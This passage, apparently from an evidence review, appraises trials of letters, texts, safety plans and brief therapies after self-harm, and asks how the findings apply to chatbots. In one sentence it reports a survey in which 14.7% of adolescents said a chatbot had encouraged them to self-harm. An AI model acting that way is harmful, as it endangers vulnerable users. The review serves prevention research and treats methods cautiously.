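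The reviews also included different people. Homan and colleagues required some intent to die, whereas 65% of the trials in the other review took people regardless of intent. Roncete and colleagues tested whether this mattered. Among trials reporting at 6 to 12 months, the estimated odds ratio for repeat self-harm was 0.57 (0.36 to 0.89) in those that required suicidal intent and 0.93 (0.80 to 1.07) in those that didn't. This difference could explain much of the apparent conflict, but it comes from comparing trials that also differed in other ways. When the researchers pooled each set of trials separately, neither result was significant.

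Homan and colleagues' pooled result for attempts also leaves out some of the most encouraging evidence on contact. Their review doesn't include the Australian, New Zealand or Iranian postcard trials. It includes the WHO trial, but that trial reported deaths and none of the outcomes they pooled. Neither review's pooled results include Motto's patients, because he recruited people in a depressive or suicidal state, whether or not they had harmed themselves.

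### How much weight can the result on deaths bear?

A two-thirds reduction in the odds of suicide would be extraordinary for such a cheap intervention. The estimate comes from seven trials that recorded 56 suicides, 13 in the intervention groups and 43 in the comparison groups. The WHO trial, which had a high risk of bias, appears to have contributed 20 of the 56.

The seven trials also tested different interventions. They include AlgoS and the Australian and Iranian postcard trials, as well as a trial of text messages and one of a short course of therapy followed by letters. Roncete and colleagues count all of these as brief intervention and contact, a category that covers in-person meetings as well as messages, so the result can't show what letters, cards or calls achieve by themselves.

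Roncete and colleagues also report a prediction interval, which many reviews leave out. Their confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.79 describes the uncertainty about the average effect across trials like these. The prediction interval runs from 0.07 to 1.62 because it also includes the variation between settings. It gives a hospital that is thinking of starting a programme the range of effects to expect with its own patients and its own usual care.

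Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patients would die by suicide without contact (again, an invented figure). The average effect would reduce that to between three and four deaths, with a confidence interval from about two to eight. The prediction interval for a new programme is wider, from fewer than one death to 16, so the evidence is consistent with a programme preventing nearly all of these deaths or increasing them. Harm isn't likely on these figures, but a hospital couldn't rule it out.

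The standard measure of disagreement between trials, I², was 0%, but with only seven trials and 56 deaths it can easily miss real differences, so the wide prediction interval may still be warranted. When Roncete and colleagues added trials in which nobody had died in either group, the odds ratio moved to 0.50 and the prediction interval narrowed to 0.27–0.94, entirely on the side of benefit. That is mildly reassuring, but a trial without deaths contains hardly any information about whether contact prevents them, so the extra precision is probably an artefact of the calculation.

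It is also odd that deaths fell so much when self-harm hardly fell. Contact could mainly help people whose next attempt would have killed them, who are too few to affect the overall count of repeats. The fall in deaths could also be due to chance, which produces the largest apparent effects when events are rare. Another large trial that counted deaths would do more to resolve this than another review.

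### Does it work without meeting anyone?

Most of this evidence mixes remote and face-to-face contact. In the WHO trial, the calls and visits followed an hour with a health worker. Even Motto's patients had spent hours with the person who later wrote to them.

Homan and colleagues could not give a separate result for remote contact. They found 11 trials of it and classed only three as effective in at least one group: the trial of the one-month phone call, a trial of coping cards and the Manchester pilot. Two of the others compared phone calls with face-to-face follow-up, which is a much harder test than comparing them with no follow-up.

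Quinlivan and colleagues wrote an overview of 23 reviews for hospital psychiatry services. They found the most consistent reductions in suicide attempts for brief contact with a personal element, especially when it included a safety plan and follow-up. Findings for remote contact alone were inconsistent.

The quality of the reviews may explain some of that inconsistency. Quinlivan and colleagues rated only two of the 23 as high quality. Both were Cochrane reviews, which follow a strict common method. They found no significant effect of phone calls, postcards, emergency cards, coping cards or letters on whether people self-harmed again. They also found no significant effect of postcards on how often people self-harmed again, despite the striking result from Newcastle.

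Of 17 earlier reviews, Homan and colleagues classified 12 as promising, three as finding no effect and two as mixed. The two Cochrane reviews are among the five less favourable ones. Counting reviews is a poor way to weigh the evidence because they often reuse the same trials. Quinlivan and colleagues found that some pairs of reviews on brief interventions shared a third or more of their studies.

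On this evidence, a service that already sees people after self-harm has reasonable grounds to follow up with a letter or a call, since doing so costs little and did no detectable harm in most trials. The case for replacing a meeting with messages is much weaker.

### Why might a short message help?

Motto's explanation was connectedness, a feeling of being joined to something meaningful outside oneself. He thought regular contact would ease a suicidal person's isolation if the other party initiated it and demanded nothing. About a quarter of the letter group wrote back with thanks or other warm words. One patient had thrown the previous letter away, regretted it, and was glad to get another. Eleven people asked for the letters to stop, and the staff complied. The replies show that many patients valued the letters, but Motto and Bostrom did not measure whether people felt more connected,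 or whether those who did were more likely to survive.

The contact also had a more practical benefit, because patients or their families sometimes asked the project's staff for help getting back into treatment when they were embarrassed or did not know where to start. The veterans' greater use of outpatient care is consistent with this, but the trials that Homan and colleagues pooled are inconclusive. The odds ratio for reaching mental health services was 2.25, with an interval from 0.71 to 7.17, and it fell to 1.09 after adjustment for missing studies. Homan and colleagues therefore suggest that contact may work mainly through psychological and social routes, but six trials with such varied results are not enough to support that.

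Roncete and colleagues draw on the interpersonal theory of suicide, which holds that the desire to die grows from feeling that one doesn't belong and is a burden to others. A message from someone who expects nothing in return could counter both feelings, and it takes little effort to read. They also suggest that the benefit may be delayed, because a person remembers the offer of help in their next crisis, perhaps months later. In their analysis, deaths were reduced only beyond 12 months. The estimate for the first six months was of slightly more deaths, with a very wide interval.

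In Motto's trial, by contrast, the gap opened in the first year, when the letters were most frequent, and narrowed as they became rarer. This is what we would expect if people benefit from contact and lose that benefit when it lapses. The later reviews don't settle the question of timing, because different trials contributed to the early and late results, and deaths counted at 18 months include those from the first six months.

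The trials can't separate these explanations because nearly all of them compared contact with no contact, and a single letter reminds people that the hospital exists, gives them an address to write to, and shows that somebody remembers them. Comparing the trials helps a little. The Newcastle team sent the same words eight times and still saw fewer readmissions, so fresh wording may matter less than Motto's staff assumed. But Motto's letters also carried the name of someone who had spent hours listening to the patient, and he did not compare them with the same letters from a stranger.

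## Does contact still help when a machine sends it?

The Newcastle postcards repeated the same words, but a hospital still sent them by post. A later trial in Sydney went further by having a computer send patients text messages, which they knew they couldn't reply to.

### Automated texts in Sydney

Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)*, enrolled 804 people who had come to one of three hospitals after self-harm. All received treatment as usual, which normally included contact from a mental health service within 24 hours of discharge. The 373 people in the text group also received nine messages over a year, starting a month after they left hospital. The messages addressed them by name, expressed concern and encouraged them to phone a crisis team or helpline if they needed to. The researchers developed three versions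 with a panel of people with lived experience and sent them in rotation.

Over two years, the rate of hospital-treated self-harm was 22% lower in the text group (rate ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.91). But 24.1% of the text group and 25.3% of the comparison group returned to hospital after self-harm at least once, and the groups did not differ in how soon they returned. As with the postcards, the texts may have reduced how often people repeated self-harm without changing how many people did. Four people in the comparison group and none in the text group died by suicide, too few deaths to support a conclusion.

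Stevens and colleagues also report 123 fewer hospital presentations in the text group, but that group had 58 fewer people. The published ratio and its interval are consistent with about 378 presentations in the comparison group and 255 in the text group. At the comparison group's rate, the 373 people in the text group would have had about 327 presentations, so the lower rate accounts for only about 70 of the 123 fewer presentations.

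The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well, because it comes from a Poisson model, which assumes that episodes occur independently among people with the same underlying risk. Under that model, 58% of people would be expected to repeat at least once at the comparison group's average of about 0.88 episodes per person. Only a quarter did, and they averaged about 3.5 episodes each. The researchers' test for this kind of clustering fell just short of statistical significance. They also ran a model that allows for clustering, but the headline figures don't come from it.

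The way the trial obtained consent could also have biased the result. Clinicians opened an envelope that assigned the patient to a group, then asked for written consent only if the patient was due to receive texts. Those who declined left the trial, so only the comparison group includes people who would have refused the texts. If those people returned to hospital more often than others, the texts would look effective even if they did nothing.

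That bias would have to be large to explain the whole result. If about 58 people are missing from the text group, they would have needed 123 episodes between them to make the two groups' rates equal. That is just over two each, more than twice the comparison group's average. The 88 people who refused or were ineligible for the trial were, if anything, slightly less likely than participants to repeat at all (p = 0.057). But that comparison doesn't show how often they repeated, and a few people with very frequent episodes could still account for much of the difference.

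The researchers also compared women and men in an unplanned analysis. The rate was 27% lower among women who received texts (0.73, 0.61 to 0.87), but there was no clear effect among men (1.06, 0.71 to 1.56). The estimate for men is so imprecise that the benefit seen in women is just within its range, so it is too early to say that texts don't work for men.

### Texts and emails to soldiers and veterans

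Kate Comtois, a psychiatry professor at the University of Washington, led a trial of 658 US soldiers and marines at risk of suicide. Half received 11 texts over a year in addition to standard care. The trial's two main outcomes were current suicidal ideation and hospitalisation or medical evacuation because of suicide risk, and neither differed significantly between the groups. However, among those who completed the study, 21 of the 233 who received texts (9%) had attempted suicide, compared with 34 of the 228 who received only standard care (15%), according to Task & Purpose's *Yes, your supportive texts to your battle buddy actually help*.

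In UW Medicine's *It doesn't take much for soldiers to feel cared for*, Comtois described the difference in attempts as the most significant finding, but Stevens and colleagues cite the trial as having found no effect on attempts. The difference is encouraging, but attempts were a secondary outcome, and the difference was only 13 people, while about 100 were missing from each group.

These texts were also less mechanical than the ones in Sydney. A clinician signed them by name, and a distressed reply led to a referral or, if there was a risk of suicide, an immediate phone call (Florida Tech's *390 Military & Caring Texts*). Recipients didn't have to answer, but clinicians often had short, friendly exchanges with those who did. The trial therefore tested being able to reach a clinician by text as well as receiving the messages.

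*Caring Letters for Military Suicide Prevention* (Luxton, Smolenski and Skopp, 2018) tested emails with 1,318 psychiatric inpatients from military and veterans' hospitals. As in Motto's study, an interviewer first met each patient, partly to establish a connection. There were three suicides among patients who received emails and seven among those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain (rate ratio 0.42, 0.11 to 1.64). The two groups were readmitted to hospital, for any reason, at about the same rate.

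The email trial was too small to show whether the emails helped, though it is sometimes described as showing no benefit. The team recruited only 28% of the patients it had planned for and reached only 32% of those for the final survey. Even if the emails had halved suicides, the trial would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it. *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2019), the published account, therefore draws no firm conclusion about their effect.

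A French team designed a trial, SIAM, to test six months of texts after a suicide attempt, starting 48 hours after discharge. The early start matters because about a third of repeat attempts happen within 30 days, and the Sydney patients had received nothing by then. Veeva's *Short Message System SMS Monitoring Intended for the Suicidal Patients* lists an enrolment of 530, and the protocol, *SIAM (Suicide intervention assisted by messages)*, includes repeat attempts, deaths and suicidal ideation among the outcomes. The team doesn't appear to have published the main results.

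### When online help was followed by more self-harm

None of these text and email trials found signs of harm, but a larger trial of a more demanding online programme did. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*) randomised 18,882 outpatients in four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. They offered one group an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a structured therapy often used with people who repeatedly self-harm. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing and "opposite action", or acting against the urge an emotion brings. Coaches sent messages to encourage practice. A second group was offered care management, with regular checks on suicide risk and help to stay in treatment, and a third received usual care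 alone.

Over 18 months, 3.9% of the people offered the course harmed themselves, compared with 3.1% of those receiving usual care (NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults*, 2022). That is about one more person for every 125 offered the course. The hazard ratio, which compares the groups' risk over time, was 1.29 (97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). Care management made no clear difference (hazard ratio 1.07, 0.84 to 1.37).

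The result could be due to chance, since the lower end of the interval is close to 1. The ratios for severe self-harm alone and for a broader definition of self-harm were also above 1, but their intervals included 1. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that the course caused harm.

The researchers suggested that some patients found the help too limited and became more discouraged. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* reports that only 39% took up the course and very few stayed with it. In both programmes, risk was highest among people who started and then stopped within three months. This fits the researchers' suggestion, but people who were getting worse may also have been more likely to stop. Care management showed this pattern without a clear increase in self-harm overall, so early dropout doesn't explain the result by itself.

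The course may also have removed too much of the original therapy. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, says that the designers chose skills that earlier research had linked to the benefits of in-person DBT. But a therapist can notice when a skill isn't helping and try something else. Someone who tries paced breathing alone on a terrible night, and feels no better, could conclude that treatment doesn't work for them. Simon told the NIH Collaboratory that without immediate feedback, a team can't know how a patient is reacting to its messages, and that it shouldn't keep contacting someone who finds them unhelpful.

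All the patients had access to specialist mental health care, so the result might have been different if the course had been compared with no help at all (SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* (2022)). Still, it is a warning for chatbot developers, because breathing and mindfulness exercises are among the easiest things for a chatbot to suggest. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) describes a pilot that already uses generative AI to teach mindfulness skills, but its 45 students, divided among three groups, were far too few to detect an increase like the one in Simon's trial.

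### Have chatbot trials measured self-harm?

No published randomised trial appears to have tested a generative chatbot with self-harm or suicidal ideation as its main outcome. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention* (2025) covered research up to May 2025 and found six randomised trials of AI. The two that involved conversation most directly were the Koko referral trial and a test of software that suggested replies to human counsellors on the Dutch helpline.

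Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found 11 studies of chatbots and suicide, including one pilot randomised trial in which Jaspr Health, a tool built for emergency departments, improved the delivery of recommended care. They also describe a GPT-4 chatbot called Mind Guardian as highly effective for users experiencing suicidal ideation. But Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, had evaluated it with 20 psychology professionals, who gave it about 6 out of 7 for qualities such as emotional support. These expert ratings can't show what happens to people at risk who use it.

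Trials of generative chatbots for depression and anxiety are more common. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment only. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a trial comparing an app with a digital workbook in 540 adults. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), anxiety, depression and well-being improved among distressed students who used a chatbot called Kai.

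These results don't necessarily apply to self-harm, because a treatment can improve someone's average mood without preventing a crisis. Some studies also leave out the people most relevant to this question. A two-week trial of the Woebot app in 2023, for example, excluded anyone who reported suicidal ideation with a plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past 12 months.

Small trials could also miss harm. If 3% of people would otherwise harm themselves during the study, roughly as in Simon's trial, that would be about three people in a control group of 100. A chatbot that doubled the risk would raise the number to about six in a chatbot group of the same size, a difference researchers could easily miss. Many trials use the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so researchers could at least publish the answers to that question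 separately and combine them across trials.

### What carries over to a chatbot?

The contact that researchers have tested differs from a conversation with a chatbot in almost every practical respect.

| | Contact in the trials | A typical general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The sender, on a schedule | The user |
| How often | Nine texts in a year in Sydney, 24 letters in five years in Motto's trial | Whenever the user wants |
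| What it asks of the person | Little or nothing | A message before each reply |
| Response | None in Sydney, a person in some other trials | Immediate, from software |
| Wording | Fixed, or written by staff | Generated for each reply |
| Who is behind it | Usually a hospital or clinical team | Often a company that provides no care |

The most transferable finding is that a person may not need to write or send each message. The Sydney patients knew their texts were automated and still seem to have had fewer repeat episodes, though there are doubts about that trial. But a clinician had explained the texts to them in hospital, and the messages pointed them towards real services. The trial therefore supports automating messages from a service that already knows the patient, but not replacing that service with software.

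The finding applies less to a chatbot that waits for the user to write first. The New Zealand study *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt* describes the essential element of caring contact as a brief message showing that the sender is aware of the person and feels positively towards them. A letter can reach someone who has withdrawn from everybody, but a chatbot normally sends nothing once the user stops writing. A scheduled check-in would be closer to what the trials tested, provided the person had agreed to it and could easily stop it. Even then, a message from a company might look like an attempt to win back a customer.

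The trials also can't show whether more contact is better. In a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth, users sent an average of 260 messages over four weeks (Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). That is about nine a day, as many as the Sydney patients received in a year. Hours of conversation with a chatbot could replace a friend or a therapist, which nine texts are unlikely to do.

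A chatbot's responsiveness might be an advantage, because it can ask whether an exercise helped and stop suggesting it if it didn't, which addresses Simon's concern about feedback. But nobody can check every chatbot reply in advance, whereas the Sydney team could check its three messages. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm. The answers are self-reported, and the survey can't show how many harmed themselves as a result. Even so, the good safety record of letters and texts doesn't show that chatbots are safe.

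The most important difference is probably that no service supports the conversation. Therabot's staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal ideation, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Kai has a human support team on call day and night, according to a news release on EurekAlert!. The results of those trials therefore reflect the work of both the chatbot and its staff, and can't be assumed to hold for a general assistant without such staff.

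Many users have care elsewhere. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people who used chatbots for emotional support, about half of whom had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year. Of all respondents, 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, and 15.3% had received no professional care in the past 12 months. Nearly all had been diagnosed with a mental health condition at some point, so these figures probably overstate how much care most chatbot users receive. A therapist also can't act on a disclosure that the patient has made only to a chatbot.

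A large chatbot company could run a direct trial, randomising consenting users to scheduled check-ins or to the ordinary product. It could count both episodes of self-harm and the number of people who had any. It would need to follow people who stopped using the chatbot, since risk in Simon's trial was highest among those who left early. That trial needed more than 6,000 people in each group to detect a difference of less than one percentage point. Few hospitals could recruit that many, but the most popular chatbots have more than enough users.

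## Which forms of help add something to contact?

A letter or text can remind people that someone is thinking of them, but it doesn't help them decide what to do when the urge to self-harm returns. A safety plan is meant to help with that decision. The best-studied version is the Safety Planning Intervention, which the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed for a clinician and patient to complete together in one session. Several therapies, lasting from three meetings to a year, go further and try to change what leads to the crisis.

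### What goes into a safety plan

The clinician first asks the person to describe a recent crisis, and explains how suicidal urges tend to rise, peak and subside. They then write the plan in the person's own words. Brown, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, list six steps:

1. Warning signs: the thoughts, moods and situations that usually come before a crisis. They tell the person when to start using the plan, ideally while the urge is still manageable.
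2. Things to do alone, such as going for a walk or watching a familiar film. These fill the time while the urge weakens, and they don't depend on anyone else being awake.
3. People and places that offer distraction. The person doesn't have to mention the crisis, only to be around others.
4. People to ask for help. They will hear about the crisis, so the list should contain only people the person could face telling.
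5. Professionals and crisis services, with their phone numbers, for when friends and family aren't enough or aren't available.
6. Safer surroundings: what the person will move out of reach, and who will help.

Anyone in immediate danger should skip the earlier steps and contact a crisis or emergency service. Other people can follow the steps in order, so they don't have to work out what to try next when it is hard to think clearly.

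Safety plans have largely replaced no-suicide contracts, in which patients promised not to harm themselves. *Safety Planning*, a review about discharge from psychiatric hospitals, found no evidence that these promises work and warned that patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician. A chatbot that asks someone to promise to stay safe until tomorrow could have the same effect.

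Craig Bryan and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches among 97 US soldiers who had come for an emergency mental health appointment. Some wrote a crisis response plan, which is similar to a safety plan, and others made a contract. Over six months, an estimated 5% of those who wrote a plan attempted suicide, compared with 19% of those who made a contract. Both groups saw a clinician, so attention alone can't explain the difference, but fewer than ten people in the trial made an attempt.

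### Do safety plans reduce self-harm?

The most cited evidence comes from Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), who followed 1,640 suicidal patients after they left emergency departments at US veterans' hospitals. At some hospitals, staff made a safety plan with each patient and phoned at least twice afterwards, while other hospitals gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of patients who received the plan and calls engaged in suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. That is a reduction of about 45%, or one fewer person engaging in suicidal behaviour for every 44 who received the plan and calls.

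This was not a randomised trial, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it one. Patients' treatment depended on which hospital they went to, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, pooled six studies and found a similar reduction in suicidal behaviour (relative risk 0.57, 0.41 to 0.80), with no clear effect on suicidal ideation. However, nearly half of their 3,536 participants came from the veterans' study, so the pooled result supports that study's finding less than it appears to.

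A randomised trial called SPIRIT has since provided a stronger test. Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, enrolled 800 people awaiting trial in two US jails. All had attempted suicide in the past month or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act. For a year, the researchers monitored the 655 who returned to the community and referred them to help in an emergency. They had randomly assigned 342 of the 655 to receive safety planning as well, which consisted of one session with a clinician in jail and phone calls from the same clinician after release. In this group, 335 attended the session and 293 took at least one call.

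The main outcome was the number of suicide events, which included attempts, preparations for an attempt, hospital stays for suicide risk, and deaths. The safety planning group had 1.82 events per person per year, and the comparison group had 3.11 (rate ratio 0.58, 0.45 to 0.78). Attempts alone were 55% less frequent in the planning group. But 45.3% of the planning group and 46.6% of the comparison group had no events, and the groups didn't differ in how soon a first event occurred.

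The benefit was concentrated among people who would otherwise have had many episodes. Only 12 of the 342 people in the planning group had ten or more in the year, compared with 27 of the 313 in the comparison group. In the postcard and text trials, a few people with frequent episodes could have distorted a similar result. That is less of a concern here because the analysis allowed for episodes clustering in the same people, and the result barely changed when the researchers capped the most extreme counts. A gap as large as 12 against 27 would also arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 trials, though that comparison was not planned in advance.

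This is some of the most relevant evidence available for someone who has repeatedly told a chatbot about self-harm. However, it comes from people at very high risk, 89% of whom had attempted suicide before, and they made their plans with a trained clinician.

It is hard to tell how much the calls contributed. The clinicians aimed for at least four calls in six months, but only 27% of the planning group completed that many, and the average was 2.4. Weinstock and colleagues measured three things that might explain the benefit: treatment use, confidence in coping with suicidal urges, and a sense of belonging. Together these accounted for only about a tenth of the benefit. The plan may have worked in a way the questionnaires missed, or the main benefit may have come from repeated calls by a clinician who had already met the person.

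Even one meeting can help. Stephanie Doupnik and colleagues (2020) pooled 14 studies of interventions that staff in hospitals and other acute settings could deliver in a single meeting, including safety planning and help arranging care. Some also included follow-up calls or letters. The odds of a later suicide attempt were about 30% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89), and the odds of reaching follow-up care were about three times as high. Symptoms of depression did not clearly improve.

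The evidence for young people is much weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found ten studies but could pool only five. Safety planning was not associated with fewer attempts, less suicidal ideation or fewer returns to hospital. The studies were small, so they could easily have missed a benefit. Most also involved parents in making the plan, which wouldn't happen if a 15-year-old made one alone with a chatbot.

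### Making the surroundings safer

The last step of the plan, means safety, puts time and distance between a person in crisis and anything they might use to harm themselves. For example, a relative might take the item home for a few weeks or keep it locked away.

Even a short delay can matter because the most dangerous part of a crisis is often brief. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first suicidal thought of that episode and the attempt. If someone would need an hour to reach the means of suicide, the urge may weaken or another person may come home during that hour. Some people will find another way, but many won't. Roughly nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

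A clinician can discuss in detail what to remove from someone's home, then check with the family that it has been done. A chatbot can't check, and a detailed list of what to remove could also serve as a list of methods. The chatbot can instead ask whether anything nearby worries the person and who could look after it for now, without naming possibilities or asking for an inventory. If the person agrees, the chatbot can help them write the message asking for this help.

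### What longer therapies add

Problem-solving therapy teaches people to define a problem, think of several responses, try one and check how it went. Simon Hatcher and colleagues (2011) tested it in New Zealand with 1,094 people who had come to hospital after self-harm. Within a year, 13.4% of the therapy group and 14.1% of the comparison group had returned after harming themselves again, practically no difference. Among people with an earlier hospital visit for self-harm, the figures were 13.5% and 22.1%. That is encouraging for people who self-harm repeatedly, but first-time patients did slightly worse with the therapy (13.4%) than without it (9.4%), so both subgroup results may be partly due to chance.

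In cognitive therapy for suicidal people, patient and therapist examine the thoughts that led up to a crisis, such as the belief that nothing will ever change, and practise responses to them. In a 2005 trial led by Gregory Brown, 120 adults who had recently attempted suicide received usual care, with or without ten sessions of this therapy. Over 18 months, 24% of the therapy group and 42% of the comparison group made another attempt. The effect of a typical programme is probably smaller. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* puts the average reduction in suicidal behaviour at about 20% compared with other mental health treatments, and reports that newer versions do better.

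Full dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) combines weekly individual therapy, a skills class and phone coaching between sessions, far more than the online course in Simon's trial offered. Elizabeth McCauley and colleagues (2018) randomised 173 adolescents with a history of repeated self-harm to six months of DBT or of supportive therapy. By the end of treatment, 54% of those assessed in the DBT group were free of self-harm, compared with 37% in the supportive therapy group. The gap narrowed over the next six months and was no longer statistically significant.

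The Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program (ASSIP) combines therapy with letters. *A study protocol of the effectiveness of the Attempted Suicide Short Intervention* describes how the patient tells the story of the attempt on video in the first session and watches the recording with the therapist in the second. In the third, the two of them write down what makes the patient vulnerable, what led to the crisis and what to do in another crisis. The therapist then sends personalised letters for two years.

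The first trial, by Gysin-Maillart, Schwab and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide*, randomised 120 people in Bern. Over two years, there were 5 suicide attempts in the ASSIP group and 41 in the comparison group, according to *Cost-effectiveness of a Brief Structured Intervention Program*. The difference in the number of people who attempted suicide was smaller but still large, at 5 compared with 16. The ASSIP group had been receiving more outpatient care before the trial, with a median of 8 visits compared with 2.5.

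Later trials haven't repeated that result. When researchers in Helsinki compared ASSIP with crisis counselling, about 29% of the ASSIP group and 35% of the counselling group attempted suicide again within two years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crisis counselling is a tougher comparison than usual care, so ASSIP may still be better than little or no help. But *A Novel Therapy for People Who Attempt Suicide* notes that the Bern trial excluded people with habitual self-harm, so we can learn little from its result about people who repeatedly disclose self-harm.

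Safety planning, cognitive therapy and ASSIP each reduced suicidal behaviour in at least one trial without clearly reducing suicidal thoughts. Someone could therefore keep mentioning suicide to a chatbot every week while their safety plan is helping. The chatbot would learn more by asking what they did when the thoughts came than only whether the thoughts have stopped.

### Safety plans on a phone

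People lose paper safety plans, or don't feel like looking at them in a crisis. Brown and colleagues tested a possible solution with 64 LGBTQ+ people aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Everyone made a safety plan with a clinician. Half also received six online sessions with a trained peer mentor and an app called STARS, which held an editable copy of the plan with phone numbers they could tap to call. At each session, the mentor asked whether they had used the plan and what had got in the way. After two months, 39% of the STARS group reported using their plan monthly, compared with 15% of the others.

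Suicidal ideation fell in both groups of the STARS trial. STARS had no clear advantage, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest one. It also can't separate the app's effect from the mentor's.

A direct comparison of app and paper would be more informative. *MYPLAN- A Smartphone-Provided Safety Plan* describes a Danish trial of this kind that enrolled 365 of a planned 546 people. Only 183 answered the 12-month questionnaire, and the summary gives no result because it was written before the two groups were unmasked. Barrigon (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital safety plan to prevent suicidal crisis*, followed 78 emergency patients in Madrid for a year to see whether activating a digital plan reduced later visits. People who activate a plan may already be more motivated than those who don't, which makes any difference hard to interpret.

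Studies of therapy apps show why a comparison group matters. In *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth*, suicidal ideation fell substantially among 59 young people using an app, but they were also in outpatient care and might have improved without the app. Only 41% finished all 12 sessions. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* randomised 339 psychiatric inpatients to an app delivering suicide-focused cognitive therapy or to a control app. The two groups did not differ in time to a first suicide attempt.

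None of these studies tested a plan that a language model had helped to write. Some commercial AI apps already offer safety plans, but Knysh and Pohrebniak found basic problems with them. Wysa's plan appeared only if the user searched for it, and its list of supporters stored names without phone numbers. None of the six apps they tested made crisis resources available offline.

### A plan drafted over three conversations

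Suppose Priya, who is 26 and works late shifts at a hotel, has told a chatbot about self-harm four times in a month. She sometimes thinks about suicide but has no plan or intention to act, and nobody else knows. On a quiet afternoon, the chatbot offers to help her write a safety plan, and she agrees. If she did intend to act, getting her urgent help would come first.

The chatbot asks her to describe the last bad night, starting with the first thing she noticed. A guest had shouted at her, she had skipped dinner, and at one in the morning she was rereading messages from her ex. These become her warning signs. She suggests a film and a walk as things to do alone, but leaves the list of people to ask for help blank. The chatbot doesn't press her or put its own name there. It adds a local crisis line that accepts texts, and asks whether she would like to come back to the blank list another time.

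Nine days later, Priya mentions that she has self-harmed again. The chatbot asks whether she tried any of the plan. The film didn't hold her attention, but the walk helped until she got home, so she replaces the film with a longer walk to a café that stays open late. She also wonders whether to tell her sister, Anjali. Priya and the chatbot draft a two-line text, and she sends it the next morning.

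By the third conversation, a month later, Anjali has visited twice and taken home something Priya didn't want nearby. Priya has a doctor's appointment on Thursday and wants to show the doctor the plan.

| Step | First draft | After two revisions | What software can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Skipped dinner, rereading old messages | Adds the walk home after a late shift | Ask about past crises and suggest patterns | Priya confirms what fits |
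| Things to do alone | A film, a short walk | A longer walk | Ask what helped and drop what didn't | Priya tries them |
| Distraction with others | The staff room at work | The late café, dinner at Anjali's | Suggest kinds of places and check opening hours | Other people have to be there |
| People to ask for help | Blank | Anjali | Help write the first message | Anjali has to know and agree |
| Professionals | A crisis line that takes texts | Her doctor, with the surgery's number | Find current details and prepare notes | A clinician assesses her and reviews the plan |
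| Safer surroundings | "Ask someone, not sure who" | Anjali is keeping something for her | Raise the subject without naming methods | Someone removes it and keeps it |

This example is invented, and researchers still need to test whether plans made this way reduce self-harm. Software can do most of the drafting if the plan is still available in the next conversation, but the last three steps are of little use until another person is involved. Priya should also keep a copy outside the chatbot, on paper or as a screenshot, with Anjali's number on it.

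## How should the reply change when the person has said it before?

When Priya mentioned self-harm a second time, the chatbot asked what had happened when she tried her safety plan. If it had treated this as a first disclosure, it would have expressed concern and given her a crisis line number again. Clinicians face a similar choice with patients who have thought about suicide for years. Their experience is useful here, although they have tested little of it in trials.

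### Suicidal thoughts that last for years

Researchers have no agreed definition of persistent or chronic suicidality, but some use the term for suicidal ideation that lasts at least a year, according to *Wavering between life and death*. Much of the clinical writing concerns borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by intense, unstable emotions and relationships. *Suicidality in Borderline Personality Disorder* describes patients who consider suicide daily for months or years, more strongly when life is stressful. Most of them never die by suicide, so the alarm they cause in clinics is not always justified. It can also distract clinicians from helping them to live better.

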